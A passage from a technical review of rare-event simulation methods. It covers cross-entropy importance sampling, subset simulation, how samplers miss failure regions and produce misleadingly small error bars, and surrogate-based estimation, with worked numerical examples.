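To estimate P(X > 4) for a standard normal, we can use normals of variance 1 as the family, with ρ = 10% and samples large enough to ignore random error. The first level is 1.28. The standard normal's average above 1.28 is 1.76, so the second sampler is centred there. The top 10% of its draws lie above 3.04, and the standard normal's average above 3.04 is 3.32, so the third sampler is centred at 3.32. More than 10% of its draws exceed 4, so the third level is 4 and the last fit is centred at 4.23. About 450 draws from this final sampler give a relative error of 10%, the same as for the normal centred at 4. This procedure gives a good tilt strength without prior knowledge of the tail. But if the variance were also free to change, the last fit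 would be the narrow normal described earlier, whose chi-squared divergence is infinite.

The weights in step 4 tie the sampler to f. de Boer and colleagues show that dropping them, and letting the level rise for as long as it can, turns the method into an optimiser. In their example, the method must recover a hidden string of ten binary digits, given only how many digits of each guess match. With 50 guesses per round, the sampler put all its probability on the right string after three rounds. This helps to find a maximum, but a sampler concentrated on the highest score no longer represents the failures in their nominal proportions.

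### What the fitted sampler can and cannot represent

Kroese and colleagues used the method to estimate the probability that a project lasts at least 20 time units. The project has ten activities, whose durations are independent exponential variables with mean 1. It takes as long as the longest of five paths through its network of activities. Four of these paths have three activities each, and the fifth has two.

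With 100,000 draws per round and ρ = 10%, the levels were 7.05, 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and 20. Nine of the ten fitted mean durations rose to between 2.2 and 4.0. The tenth, for an activity that lies only on the short path, stayed near 1.2. A final million draws gave an estimate of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 2%. A million draws with plain simulation produced three late projects, giving an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 60%.

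A hand calculation supports the smaller figure. Three such durations add up to 20 or more with probability 4.56 × 10⁻⁷, and summing the probabilities for all five paths gives an upper bound of 1.87 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is a little lower because the sum counts cases where two paths are late together more than once.

The method can also start from a chosen probability and estimate the level that is exceeded with that probability. Kroese and colleagues estimated the duration that the project has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of exceeding as 18.08, with a relative error of 0.1%.

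de Boer and colleagues give timings for a smaller problem, the probability that the shortest route across a five-link network with random link lengths is longer than 2. The stages took less than half a second with 1,000 draws each. A final 100,000 draws took three seconds and gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain simulation needed 100 million draws and nearly two hours for the same accuracy.

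A relative error of 2% from a million draws is good in practice, but it means a squared relative error of about 400 per draw, which is far from zero variance. Late projects usually have one long path, but the family treats the durations as independent, so it can only make all the paths longer at once.

This limitation matters more for the dodecahedron network from the last section, where Botev and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method. With 10,000 draws, its relative error was between 63% and 98%, compared with about 1% for their own method. They gave each link an exponential variable, counted the link as failed if the variable exceeded 1, and let the sampler change only the rate of each variable. Under g*, the three links at each end fail about half the time and otherwise behave normally, and no single exponential distribution fits both behaviors. A rough calculation for links that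 fail one time in a thousand gives a relative error of about 110% even for the distribution in this family closest to g*, so better fitting would not have helped.

Botev, Ridder and Rojas-Nandayapa (2013), in *Semiparametric Cross Entropy for Rare-Event Simulation*, widen the family to every distribution in which the variables are independent. They prove that the closest one to g* gives each variable the distribution it has on its own under g*, and they estimate those distributions from Markov chain samples. In tests on sums of ten Weibull variables, a family that includes heavy-tailed distributions, their method took between about 4 and 87,000 times less computing time than a specialised estimator to reach the same accuracy. But distributions with independent variables still can't represent dependence, such as three links failing together.

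Fitting many parameters brings a different problem, which is that the estimated error can be far too small. In another test by Kroese and colleagues, 80 components each fail with probability 0.1, and the system fails if at least 48 of them do. The true probability is 8.10 × 10⁻²⁸. Five rounds of 10,000 draws with ρ = 1%, followed by 50,000 final draws, gave 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%. The true probability is more than five estimated standard errors above that result.

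Here the family contains a very good sampler, which gives every component a failure probability of about 0.6. But each round estimates 80 probabilities from its 100 best draws, and these estimates scatter widely around 0.6. Each weight is a product of 80 factors, so modest errors in the estimates compound.

Kroese and colleagues then skipped the stages and sampled from g* directly with a Gibbs sampler, a Markov chain that redraws one component at a time given all the others. If exactly 47 of the others have failed, the component must fail, and if more have failed, it fails with its nominal probability. The fitted probability for a component is the unweighted fraction of states in which it has failed. With 10,000 states for fitting and the same 50,000 final draws, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 1%. This method requires an explicit formula for the score. If the score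 comes from a black-box simulation, the simplest remedy is to use more draws per round of the staged method, and Kroese and colleagues report that using 100,000 instead of 10,000 improves it considerably.

For multi-step processes, a family can contain g* itself. Ridder (2018), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, lets every transition probability vary freely and shows that the cross-entropy solution is then exactly the zero-variance sampler. The new probability of moving from y to y′ is the average number of such moves in a failing run divided by the average number of all moves out of y in a failing run. On the four-state walk, every failing run moves from 2 up to 3 once, and from 2 back down to 1 an average of 0.099 times. The new probability of moving from 2 to 3 is therefore 1/1.099, or about 0.91, which matches the result from the formula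 with the value function V.

Counting moves can replace solving equations for V only if some runs fail. Ridder gets these failures without using levels. In a test on a queue, the first sampler made the queue as likely to grow as to shrink, so long queues were fairly common. Ridder then refitted the sampler ten times. The relative error of the final estimates stayed bounded as the queue length that counted as failure rose from 10 to 250, where the probability of failure is about 10⁻²⁵.

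### A soft failure test

Each refit in the standard method ignores 90% to 99% of the draws, because only those above the level count. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, describe an improved version that uses all of them. It keeps the level at γ from the start and replaces the hard test I(x) with a soft one,

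Φ((s(x) − γ)/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and τ sets how gradual the test is. Outcomes short of failure now get partial credit. In the P(X > 4) example with τ = 2, a draw at 3 counts as 0.31 of a failure and a draw at 1 as 0.07. With τ = 0.5 the same draws count as 0.02 and 10⁻⁹. As τ goes to zero, the soft test becomes the hard one.

Each round uses a smaller τ than the last. The method picks the τ that brings the standard deviation of the weights, including the soft test, as close as possible to δ times their mean, with δ fixed in advance. The effective sample size is then about N/(1 + δ²), so no round depends on only a handful of draws. Choosing τ needs no new simulation runs because the scores are already known. The rounds stop when the soft test is close enough to the hard one that the ratio between them, over the current draws, also meets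 the target δ. The last N draws then give the estimate of p.

Uribe and colleagues also mention a logistic version of the test, ½(1 + tanh((s(x) − γ)/τ)). When s(x) is well below γ, this is close to exp(2(s(x) − γ)/τ), so it reweights those outcomes as exponential tilting with strength 2/τ would. Unlike the tilt, it levels off at 1 once an outcome has clearly failed, so it stops giving extra weight to higher scores.

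The soft test also has a gradient, which the hard test lacks. Uribe and colleagues use it to find the few directions in the input space that matter for failure, and fit the sampler only along those. They write that without such a reduction, the method is limited to problems with at most a few hundred dimensions.

### Subset simulation and splitting

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, has no family to fit. It moves the samples themselves toward failure. Let F₁, F₂, …, F_T be the sets of outcomes that reach successively higher levels, with F_T the failure set. Each set contains the next, so

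p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_T | F_{T−1}).

Every factor can be fairly large even when p is tiny. For P(X > 4), the levels 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72 split the probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ into four factors of 0.1 and a last factor of 0.317.

The method starts with N draws from f and sets the first level so that a fraction ρ of them lies above it. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ρ. Each draw above the level starts a short Markov chain, which follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule from the last section but treats every outcome above the level as a failure. With ρ = 0.1, ten steps per chain bring the population back to N. The method then sets the next level in the same way and continues until the level reaches γ. The estimate is ρ^(T−1) multiplied by the fraction of the last population that has failed.

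If the draws within each level were independent, a relative error of 10% on P(X > 4) would take about 3,800 draws per level, or 19,000 in all, compared with 3.2 million for plain simulation. The number of draws grows with the square of log(1/p), rather than with 1/p as in plain simulation. Real chains need more draws because neighbouring states resemble each other and many samples descend from the same few survivors. The estimates can also be strongly skewed. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated a standard example 500 times and found that the logarithms of the estimates were roughly normal but the estimates were not, so their mean and standard deviation don't give a sensible confidence interval.

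Multilevel splitting applies the same product to processes that unfold over time. Whenever a simulated path reaches a new level, the program makes several copies of it and continues each one with fresh random numbers. Multilevel splitting also has versions for problems without a time dimension, and Botev and colleagues used one to find their 20 starting states on the dodecahedron network. Each round kept the best 20 of 40 states and ran a two-step chain from each.

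### The need for a graded score

All these methods need a graded score. If the only information is whether an outcome failed, nearly all the first draws tie at zero, there is no top 10%, and the method is no better than plain simulation. Sometimes a score can be constructed for a binary outcome. The two nodes in the dodecahedron network are either connected or not, but Botev and colleagues gave each link a continuous variable, so they could score a state by how close the variables are to disconnecting the nodes. They take the largest variable on each path between the nodes, and the score is the smallest of these values. Failure means that the score exceeds 1.

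The score must also let through, at each level, enough of the outcomes that lead to the main failure region. Two scores can define the same failures, and therefore the same failure probability, but still send the samples to different regions.

Breitung constructed examples in which the score leads samples in the wrong direction. In the best known, a system has two independent standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂, and fails if u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5. The first kind of failure accounts for 99% of the total probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers usually work with a safety margin that falls to zero at failure, which is a score with the sign reversed. Here the margin is the smaller of two numbers. One is 0.85 − 0.1u₁ until u₁ reaches 3.5, and then 4 − u₁. The other is 2.3 − u₂ until u₂ reaches 2, and then 0.5 − 0.1u₂. The first number therefore falls slowly near the origin and steeply further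 out, while the second does the opposite.

The following probabilities come directly from these formulas and the normal distribution.

| Margin at most | Probability through u₁ | Probability through u₂ | Share through u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.061 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
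| 0 (failure) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% |

The route to the main failure region narrows at margins between 0.5 and 0.3, where it contains about one outcome in 200. If 100 samples survive at a level in this range, most runs will have none on the route. Later samples are unlikely to return to it, because a chain could get back only through outcomes that are extreme in both inputs at once. Without samples on the route, a run gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

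Kanjilal and Bect ran subset simulation on this example 10,000 times with 500 samples per level. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, but most runs were far too low. In a few runs, some samples got through the bottleneck and multiplied, and the high estimates from those runs offset the low ones. The typical error, measured as the root mean square on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of nearly 80, and it was still a factor of 5 with 4,000 samples per level.

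The cross-entropy method sets its levels the same way, so its sampler can also drift toward u₂ = 5. The final weights keep the estimate right on average, but a sample centred there would hardly ever contain an outcome with u₁ above 4. Learning an approximation to the margin does not prevent this problem either. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) describes a method that does this and reports that most of the method's runs on this example began by underestimating the failure probability.

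In another of Breitung's examples, the failure set stays the same and only the score changes. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4. When the score was the smaller of the margins 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation gave roughly the right answer, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaced the second margin with a logistic curve that reaches zero at the same point, and reports that the samples moved toward u₁ = 5 and the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The formula as printed should not have this effect, because near the origin the logistic margin is about 0.5 and the other is 5, so the smaller margin still guides the samples toward u₂ = −4. But multiplying the logistic margin by 20, which leaves the failure set unchanged, does. Of the 10% of outcomes with the smallest margins, only about one in 650 is then on the way to u₂ = −4, the more probable failure.

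Samples can also die out by chance when the score favours no direction. Breitung tested a system that fails when the product u₁u₂ is large in absolute value, which gives four equally likely failure regions. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions only 9 times, three regions 29 times, two 11 times and one once. Breitung expected this to make the estimates systematically too low. But in Kanjilal and Bect's 10,000 runs on a similar system, the average estimate with 500 samples per level was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, above the true value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. When one region dies out, copies from the others take its place, so the estimated failure probability stays about right even though the samples are a poor guide to how the system fails.

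Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the space into sectors around the origin and giving each sector its own levels, so that samples in different sectors are not ranked against each other. On the two-input example with the bottleneck, with 500 samples per level, this cut the typical error from a factor of nearly 80 to about 3. But the sectors have to separate the failure regions. When they put the main region in the same sector as half of the smaller one, the error was as large as with ordinary subset simulation. An engineer may know the system well enough to choose good sectors. Otherwise, the obvious choice is one sector for each combination of signs of the inputs, which means four sectors for two inputs but over a million for twenty. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose another modification for trapped samples.

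*Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the widely used reliability package OpenTURNS, warns that subset simulation can fail to converge to the true failure probability on problems like Breitung's counterexamples. Breitung advises using subset simulation only where an independent method can check the result.

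## Missed failure modes and misleadingly small error bars

Subset simulation can miss a failure region and give an estimate a hundred times too low. Importance sampling can do the same, and the standard error computed from the draws often doesn't reveal the problem. The weights still make the estimator unbiased. But if the sampler almost never draws from one route to failure, the rare draws that correct for this have enormous weights, and nearly every run misses them and gives an estimate that is too low.

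### A second failure region

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a case that extends the P(X > 4) example. The system now fails if a standard normal variable X exceeds 4 or falls below −4.04. The new region has probability 2.67 × 10⁻⁵, about 84% of the old one's, and the total failure probability is 5.84 × 10⁻⁵. The sampler is still the normal centred at 4.

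Under this sampler, a draw below −4.04 has probability 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. A run of 1,000 draws almost certainly contains none, and the estimate is then about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is 46% too low. The relative error computed from the draws is about 7%, so the true value lies more than 12 standard errors above the estimate. A million draws would reduce the computed error to 0.2%, but the estimate would still be 46% too low.

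The estimator is unbiased only because a few runs produce absurd estimates. A draw at −4.04 has a weight of exp(8 + 4 × 4.04), or 31 billion, and the average weight in the second region is about 60 billion. Roughly one run in 2.2 trillion contains a draw in that region, and its estimate of the failure probability is typically in the tens of millions. Averaged over all runs, these estimates contribute exactly the missing 2.67 × 10⁻⁵.

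The true standard deviation of the 1,000-draw estimate is about a million times the failure probability. Reducing it to 10% of that probability would take 10¹⁷ draws, compared with 1.7 million for plain simulation. Even in typical runs, the shifted sampler is less accurate than plain simulation beyond about 80,000 draws, because plain simulation's random error is then below 46%.

### Why the draws give no warning

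The standard error comes from the spread of the terms that turned up, and in a typical run these all come from the first region. Nor would a better statistic help. Compare this system with one that fails only above 4. With probability 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, the same 1,000 draws produce identical data for both systems, so no test of the draws can tell them apart. The effective sample size among the failures is about 180 either way. (A harm score that overlooks a dangerous hypothesis can hide it from a sampler in a similar way.)

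The relative standard error computed from the draws can never exceed 100%, however large the true one is. This is because all the terms in the estimate are non-negative, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of the example. Failure means X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k below 3, and the sampler is a normal distribution centred at γ. The true relative variance grows exponentially with γ. But if the number of draws N grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate converges to P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the region the sampler targets. They also show that the observed relative variance per draw is at most of order N², except with probability below 2⁻ᴺ. This bound is large, and weaker than the limit of N that arithmetic already gives whenever a run contains at least one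 failure. The error bar is misleading because the draws accurately measure only the spread within the known region.

Stopping rules make the problem worse. People often sample until the computed relative error falls below a chosen level. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) points out that this error can be temporarily small because the draws with the largest weights have not appeared yet, and the rule then stops the simulation too early.

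### How many draws a poor sampler needs

Choi and Glynn also work out what a poor sampler estimates before it has enough draws. They consider the average of n independent variables, where failure means that the average lands in a set A, and let the number of draws grow as exp(rn). For large n, the draws reach only the part of A that the sampler produces at least once in about exp(rn) attempts, so the estimate approximates the probability of that part. As r increases, the part grows and the estimate rises toward the true value, which it reaches at roughly the sample size given by Chatterjee and Diaconis's exp(KL) rule. Choi derived the same rule independently in a 2014 dissertation, on which the paper is based.

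A sampler can underestimate in this way even when there is only one failure region. For the original problem, P(X > 4), the lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal centred at 10 is typically about 6.8. The estimate is usually around 10⁻¹¹, which is close to the probability of exceeding 6.7 and more than a million times too low. Tilting too little is easier to notice because the draws contain no failures and the estimate is zero. In Choi and Glynn's experiments with averages of normal variables, samplers tilted too far gave low but plausible estimates until the number of draws reached the predicted size.

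With two failure regions, the accuracy can stop improving over a very wide range of sample sizes. Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −4.8, so the second region holds 2.4% of the failure probability. With the normal centred at 4, random error dominates up to about 7,500 draws. After that, the estimate stays 2.4% too low until about 10¹⁸ draws, when the sampler starts to reach the second region. Plain simulation becomes more accurate at about 50 million draws. Choi and Glynn plot the same plateau for a similar pair of thresholds, and conclude that the better of two samplers depends on the computing budget and the accuracy wanted, not on the variance alone.

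The exp(KL) rule can mislead when the failures fall into separate groups. With failure regions above 4 and below −4.04, the divergence is 16.4, so the rule gives 13 million draws. But an estimate from 13 million draws would still be 46% too low. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. That logarithm is about 0.8 for typical failures on the right and about 35 for those on the left, so the average of 16.4 is far from the typical value in either group.

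### Counterexamples and failures in published tests

*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) is the best known warning about a common recipe that tilts the sampler toward the most likely failure. The recipe is based on large deviations theory, which describes how fast rare-event probabilities shrink and which outcomes dominate them. The paper gives examples in which the recipe provably performs badly. As the event gets rarer, the variance can fall more slowly than that of a naive estimator, or even rise. It can also be infinite. In all the examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

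Bai and colleagues reran one of them. Each step of a random walk is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. The walk fails if the average of m steps is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5, and the sampler tilts every step toward the upper limit. Samples that reach the lower limit have such large weights that the variance grows roughly as exp(0.86m). For m = 100, the variance is around 10³⁷, while the failure probability is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the limits were 2 and −2, the variance would be infinite at every m, because the required tilt strength would be 1 and the weights would grow as fast as the exponential variable's tail shrinks.

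In L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's reliability tests, their own approximation of the zero-variance sampler did well, but some older methods failed badly. One of these methods, balanced failure biasing, raises the chance that a component fails before the next repair and makes all types of component equally likely to be the one that fails. Another, which they call SBLR, keeps the weight bounded over any cycle of states. They used about a million runs for each method. The relative errors below are calculated from the variances they report.

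| Units per type (ε = 0.001) | Method | Estimate | True value | Computed relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | SBLR | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 77% |
| 12 | Balanced failure biasing | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 97% |
| 12 | SBLR | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 63% |

The small variances are misleading. In the first row the variance per run is 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which makes the standard error 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, yet the true value is more than 100,000 standard errors above the estimate. Dividing the standard error by the estimate would have given a warning, because a relative error close to the 100% limit means that one or two runs supply almost the whole estimate. Even that understates the problem, because a 100% error bar suggests that an estimate is off by a factor of about two, and these were off by factors of 10⁵, 10¹² and 10¹⁷.

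In the 12-unit system, the methods probably missed the main route to failure. The system goes down when eleven units of one type have failed, which is most likely to happen through eleven failures of that type in a row. If balanced failure biasing simulates a failure rather than a repair half the time, it produces such a sequence for a given type about once in 180 million runs. The failing runs it does produce include extra failures of other types, and each extra failure makes the path at least several hundred times less probable under the nominal distribution.

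*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, September 2026) shows the same effect in a symmetric problem. The rare event is that some letter makes up at least half of n random draws from four equally likely letters. A sampler aimed at one letter draws it with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. As n grows, its estimate settles at a quarter of the true value, with a small computed error. For n = 100, a given one of the other letters makes up at least half of the draws in only about 2 of every 10¹⁴ samples. Balsubramani also proves that the relative variance from each missed region grows exponentially in n, at a rate set by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the typical failure there and the sampler.

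### When a missed region does little harm

Bai and colleagues used their examples mainly to argue that people worry too much about missed regions. On the random walk from Glasserman and Wang, the badly behaved sampler gave good answers. The lower side holds 0.8% of the failure probability at m = 10 and a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at m = 100. With 10,000 draws, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for m = 30, 50 and 100, and about 92% of the time for m = 10. The enormous variance came from events that never happened in the experiments and contributed very little to the failure probability.

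They prove that this is typical as events get rarer. If one failure point is strictly more likely than all the others, tilting toward that point alone gives an accurate estimate with high probability, provided the number of draws does not grow exponentially. They call this property probabilistic efficiency. The proof relies on the other regions becoming a negligible share of the total failure probability, which may happen only when failure is extremely rare. In the example with limits of 4 and −4.04, if both limits move outward in the same proportion, the second region's share falls to 1% only when the first limit reaches about 21, where the failure probability is around 10⁻¹⁰¹.

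Bai and colleagues introduced this example themselves as a caution, and they recommend the traditional criteria wherever someone can find all the regions. They also call an error of 46% arguably acceptable because the estimate has the right order of magnitude. That is reasonable for a probability needed only to the nearest power of ten, but it's a poor defence if the aim is to find out how a system fails, because the draws contain no example of nearly half the failures.

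A missed region can also be harmless because it is close to the regions the sampler covers. Bai and colleagues estimated how often random noise on an image of a handwritten digit makes a small neural network misclassify it. The failure set has very many regions, but a sampler aimed only at the most likely failure still reached the others in about 1% of its draws. Its estimates were almost indistinguishable from those of samplers aimed at 20 or 40 regions. A missed region is dangerous when it holds a substantial share of the failure probability and lies far from everything the sampler covers.

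### Mixtures that cover every known mode

If the regions are known, the remedy is to sample from a mixture with one component aimed at each. Each sample's weight is the nominal density divided by the density of the whole mixture. With k components in equal shares, no weight is more than k times what it would be with the matching component alone.

For failures above 4 or below −4.04, an equal mixture of normals centred at 4 and −4.04 needs about 460 draws for a relative error of 10%, compared with 450 for the original problem with one region. Covering the second region takes few extra draws because the weights and the probability being estimated both roughly double. On Balsubramani's four-letter problem, estimates from a mixture over all four letters stayed within 2% of the exact value at every sample size he tried.

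The family of samplers has to include some that cover both failure regions. Among normals with variance 1, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the two-sided failures is centred at their average, 0.34, which is far from both regions. The cross-entropy method with this family would therefore sample almost as plain simulation does.

Arief and colleagues state the general guarantee that, for normal inputs, a mixture of normals centred at all the dominating points reaches a given relative accuracy with a number of draws that grows only polynomially in log(1/p). A dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of the failure set. Each one has a plane through it, perpendicular to the direction in which the density falls fastest there, and every failure must lie beyond at least one of these planes.

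Finding all the dominating points takes a lot of computation. For the digit-reading network, which has only two layers of 20 neurons, Bai and colleagues searched for a week and found 100 dominating points, with an unknown number left. Their search solves an optimisation problem for each point and requires the network's exact weights. Adding components to the mixture also leaves fewer draws for each one. On a ten-step random walk with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷, a mixture over all ten dominating points gave intervals 28% wider on average than a sampler aimed at one point. The mixture's intervals contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the single-point sampler.

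The guarantee covers only the regions on the list. A mixture over 99 of 100 regions has the same weakness as the normal centred at 4 if the omitted region is probable and far away.

### Keeping a share of nominal draws

A defensive mixture guards against regions that nobody has found. It draws from the nominal distribution f with probability α and from the chosen sampler g otherwise, so its density is αf + (1 − α)g. The weight is then

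w(x) = f(x)/(α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)) ≤ 1/α.

With α = 10%, no weight can exceed 10 and the support condition holds, whatever g is. The relative variance per draw is at most 1/(αp) − 1, so the method needs at most about 1/α times as many draws as plain simulation. In regions that g covers well, the weights are 1/(1 − α) times as large, an increase of about 11%.

Mixing in nominal draws removes the infinite variances and the weights of 31 billion, but does much less to prevent silent underestimation. In the two-sided example, only the nominal draws reach the second region, and with α = 10% that happens about once in 370,000 draws. A run of 1,000 draws has a 99.7% chance of missing the region, in which case it gives the same low estimate and small error bar as before.

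| Sampler for failures above 4 or below −4.04 | Typical estimate from 1,000 draws | Draws for a true relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution (plain simulation) | 0 | 1.7 million |
| Normal centred at 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| The same, with 10% nominal draws | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 million |
| The same, with 50% nominal draws | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 million |
| Normals centred at 4 and −4.04, half each | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 460 |

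Choi and Glynn reach a similar conclusion more generally. On their logarithmic scale, a mixture is as accurate at each sample size as its best component. Adding nominal draws therefore helps only once there are enough draws for plain simulation to beat the original sampler. Until then the mixture loses some efficiency, and if half its draws are nominal, it doubles the weights of the failures it finds. They advise caution. A small share of nominal draws still protects against missed failures, with little loss of efficiency, when the sample can be nearly as large as plain simulation would need. For much rarer events, the nominal draws will never find a failure.

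### Settling for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues developed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) for systems such as self-driving cars, where the accident rate to beat is about 1.5 per hundred million miles and nobody can write down the failure set. They argue that in such cases the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting can both underestimate the failure probability p without any warning sign. Deep-PrAE instead estimates an upper bound on p.

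In the first stage, any sampler, including those two, can produce a batch of outcomes, and a simulation labels each one as safe or as a failure. A neural network learns to separate the two groups. The method then moves the network's cutoff until the region the network classifies as failure includes every real failure. In the second stage, the method finds the dominating points of this enlarged region and draws from a mixture that covers all of them. Because the enlarged region is known explicitly, the method can check that its list of points is complete.

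Moving the cutoff far enough requires an assumption that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity, under which increasing any input of a failure cannot make it safe. An outcome must therefore be safe if each of its inputs is no larger than the same input of a known safe outcome. The method classifies an outcome as safe only if this rule shows it is safe, given the safe samples, so it never mistakes a failure for a safe outcome. Under this assumption, the estimate has only a small, chosen probability of falling more than a chosen percentage below p, and the second stage needs a moderate number of draws.

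The bound can be loose, though. Take the failure set from Breitung's example in the last section, where the system fails if u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5 and p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the only useful safe sample is (3.5, 4.5), the method must count everything with u₁ above 3.5 or u₂ above 4.5 as a failure, and the bound is at least 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times p. A safe sample at (3.9, 4.9) would bring it down to about 1.5 times p. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, describe the bound as tight if the network can represent the failure set well, and correct but conservative if it can't. A tight bound is harder to get with many inputs, because a safe sample rules out failure only for outcomes that are no larger in every input. With twenty independent inputs, the chance that one random outcome is no larger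 than another in every input is about one in a million.

The monotonicity assumption also excludes the example that opened this section. If failure lies both above 4 and below −4.04, a safe draw at 3 would wrongly imply that −5 is safe too. Replacing X with its absolute value would fix this, but only someone who already knew about the second region would think to do it.

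## Replacing the failure test with a learned approximation

Deep-PrAE gives an upper bound instead of an estimate because its final stage uses a neural network to classify outcomes as failures or non-failures. Other methods also use a learned approximation of the failure test, called a surrogate, but estimate the failure probability itself. They usually use a surrogate because the real test is slow. If one run takes minutes or hours, there may be time for only a few hundred.

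### Choosing samples and judging them

A surrogate can choose the samples, judge them, or do both. If it only chooses them and the true test judges each one, the estimator is the usual average of I(x) f(x)/g(x). It is unbiased under the support condition, and a poor surrogate only makes it need more samples. If the surrogate also judges, its own failure set replaces the true one. The estimate then converges to a different probability p_s, and

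p_s − p = P(false alarms) − P(missed failures),

with both probabilities under the nominal distribution f. The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so drawing more of them only narrows the error bar around the wrong value.

Robjanghvad and Youwai used one cheap model in both roles in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (October 2026). They studied a soil slope 3 metres high whose strength varies randomly from place to place and takes 200 random numbers to describe. The slope fails if its factor of safety, roughly the available strength divided by the strength needed, is below 1. The expensive test is a neural network that solves the equations of soil mechanics for each slope in 15 to 20 seconds. The cheap model is Bishop's method, a traditional calculation that searches for the circle along which the soil would slide most easily.

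The original failure test found one failure among 1,000 ordinary draws. Robjanghvad and Youwai then used Bishop's method to choose the centre of a shifted normal distribution, and ran the original test on 300 draws from it. Of these, 128 failed, and the reweighted estimate of the failure probability was 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, with a relative error of 15%. Using Bishop's method instead of the original test to classify the same 300 draws gave an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, lower by a factor of 8.3.

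Bishop's factor of safety is only about 3% too high for a typical slope. But in a similar slope with weaker soil, the factor of safety had a standard deviation of about 9%, so a 3% error is a third of a standard deviation. Failure begins about three standard deviations from the mean, where a shift of that size changes the probability of failure by a factor of about three. In the weakest slopes, which are the ones that fail, the error is 5%, which changes the probability by a factor of about eight.

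A surrogate fitted to data can go wrong in the same way. Robjanghvad and Youwai fitted a linear formula for the logarithm of the factor of safety to the 1,000 ordinary draws. Using this formula to decide which draws fail gives a failure probability of 16 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1.7 times the importance-sampling estimate and above its 95% interval of 6.5 to 12 × 10⁻⁴. After they added the 300 draws from near the failure region to the training data, the formula gave 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, just inside the interval.

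They also trained a neural surrogate on 1,020 of the combined 1,300 slopes, and it evaluated 4 million new ones in about nine seconds. The estimate was 7.0 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval of 6.8 to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴. This interval covers only sampling error. They calculate that a systematic error of 2% in the surrogate's factor of safety would roughly double or halve the estimate.

Even errors that average to zero bias a small probability upwards, because more outcomes lie just short of failure than just beyond it. Suppose the test in the P(X > 4) example adds a random error with standard deviation 0.2 to X. The measured value then exceeds 4 with probability 4.39 × 10⁻⁵, which is 38% too high. The results of the expensive test in the slope study also scatter by about 3% around those of a standard engineering program, and Robjanghvad and Youwai estimate that this inflates a probability near 10⁻³ by up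 to a factor of two.

### The correction factor

Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) found a way to use a surrogate's judgements without accepting their bias. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that passes through every tested point and gives a mean and a standard deviation for the safety margin anywhere else. From these it computes π(x), the predicted probability that outcome x is a failure. Averaging π under the nominal distribution gives the surrogate-based failure probability

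p_π = E_f[π(X)].

An earlier proposal took p_π as the answer. Dubourg and colleagues objected that it mixes the randomness of the system with uncertainty about the surrogate, and that nobody can separate the two afterwards. They use π to build a sampling distribution instead:

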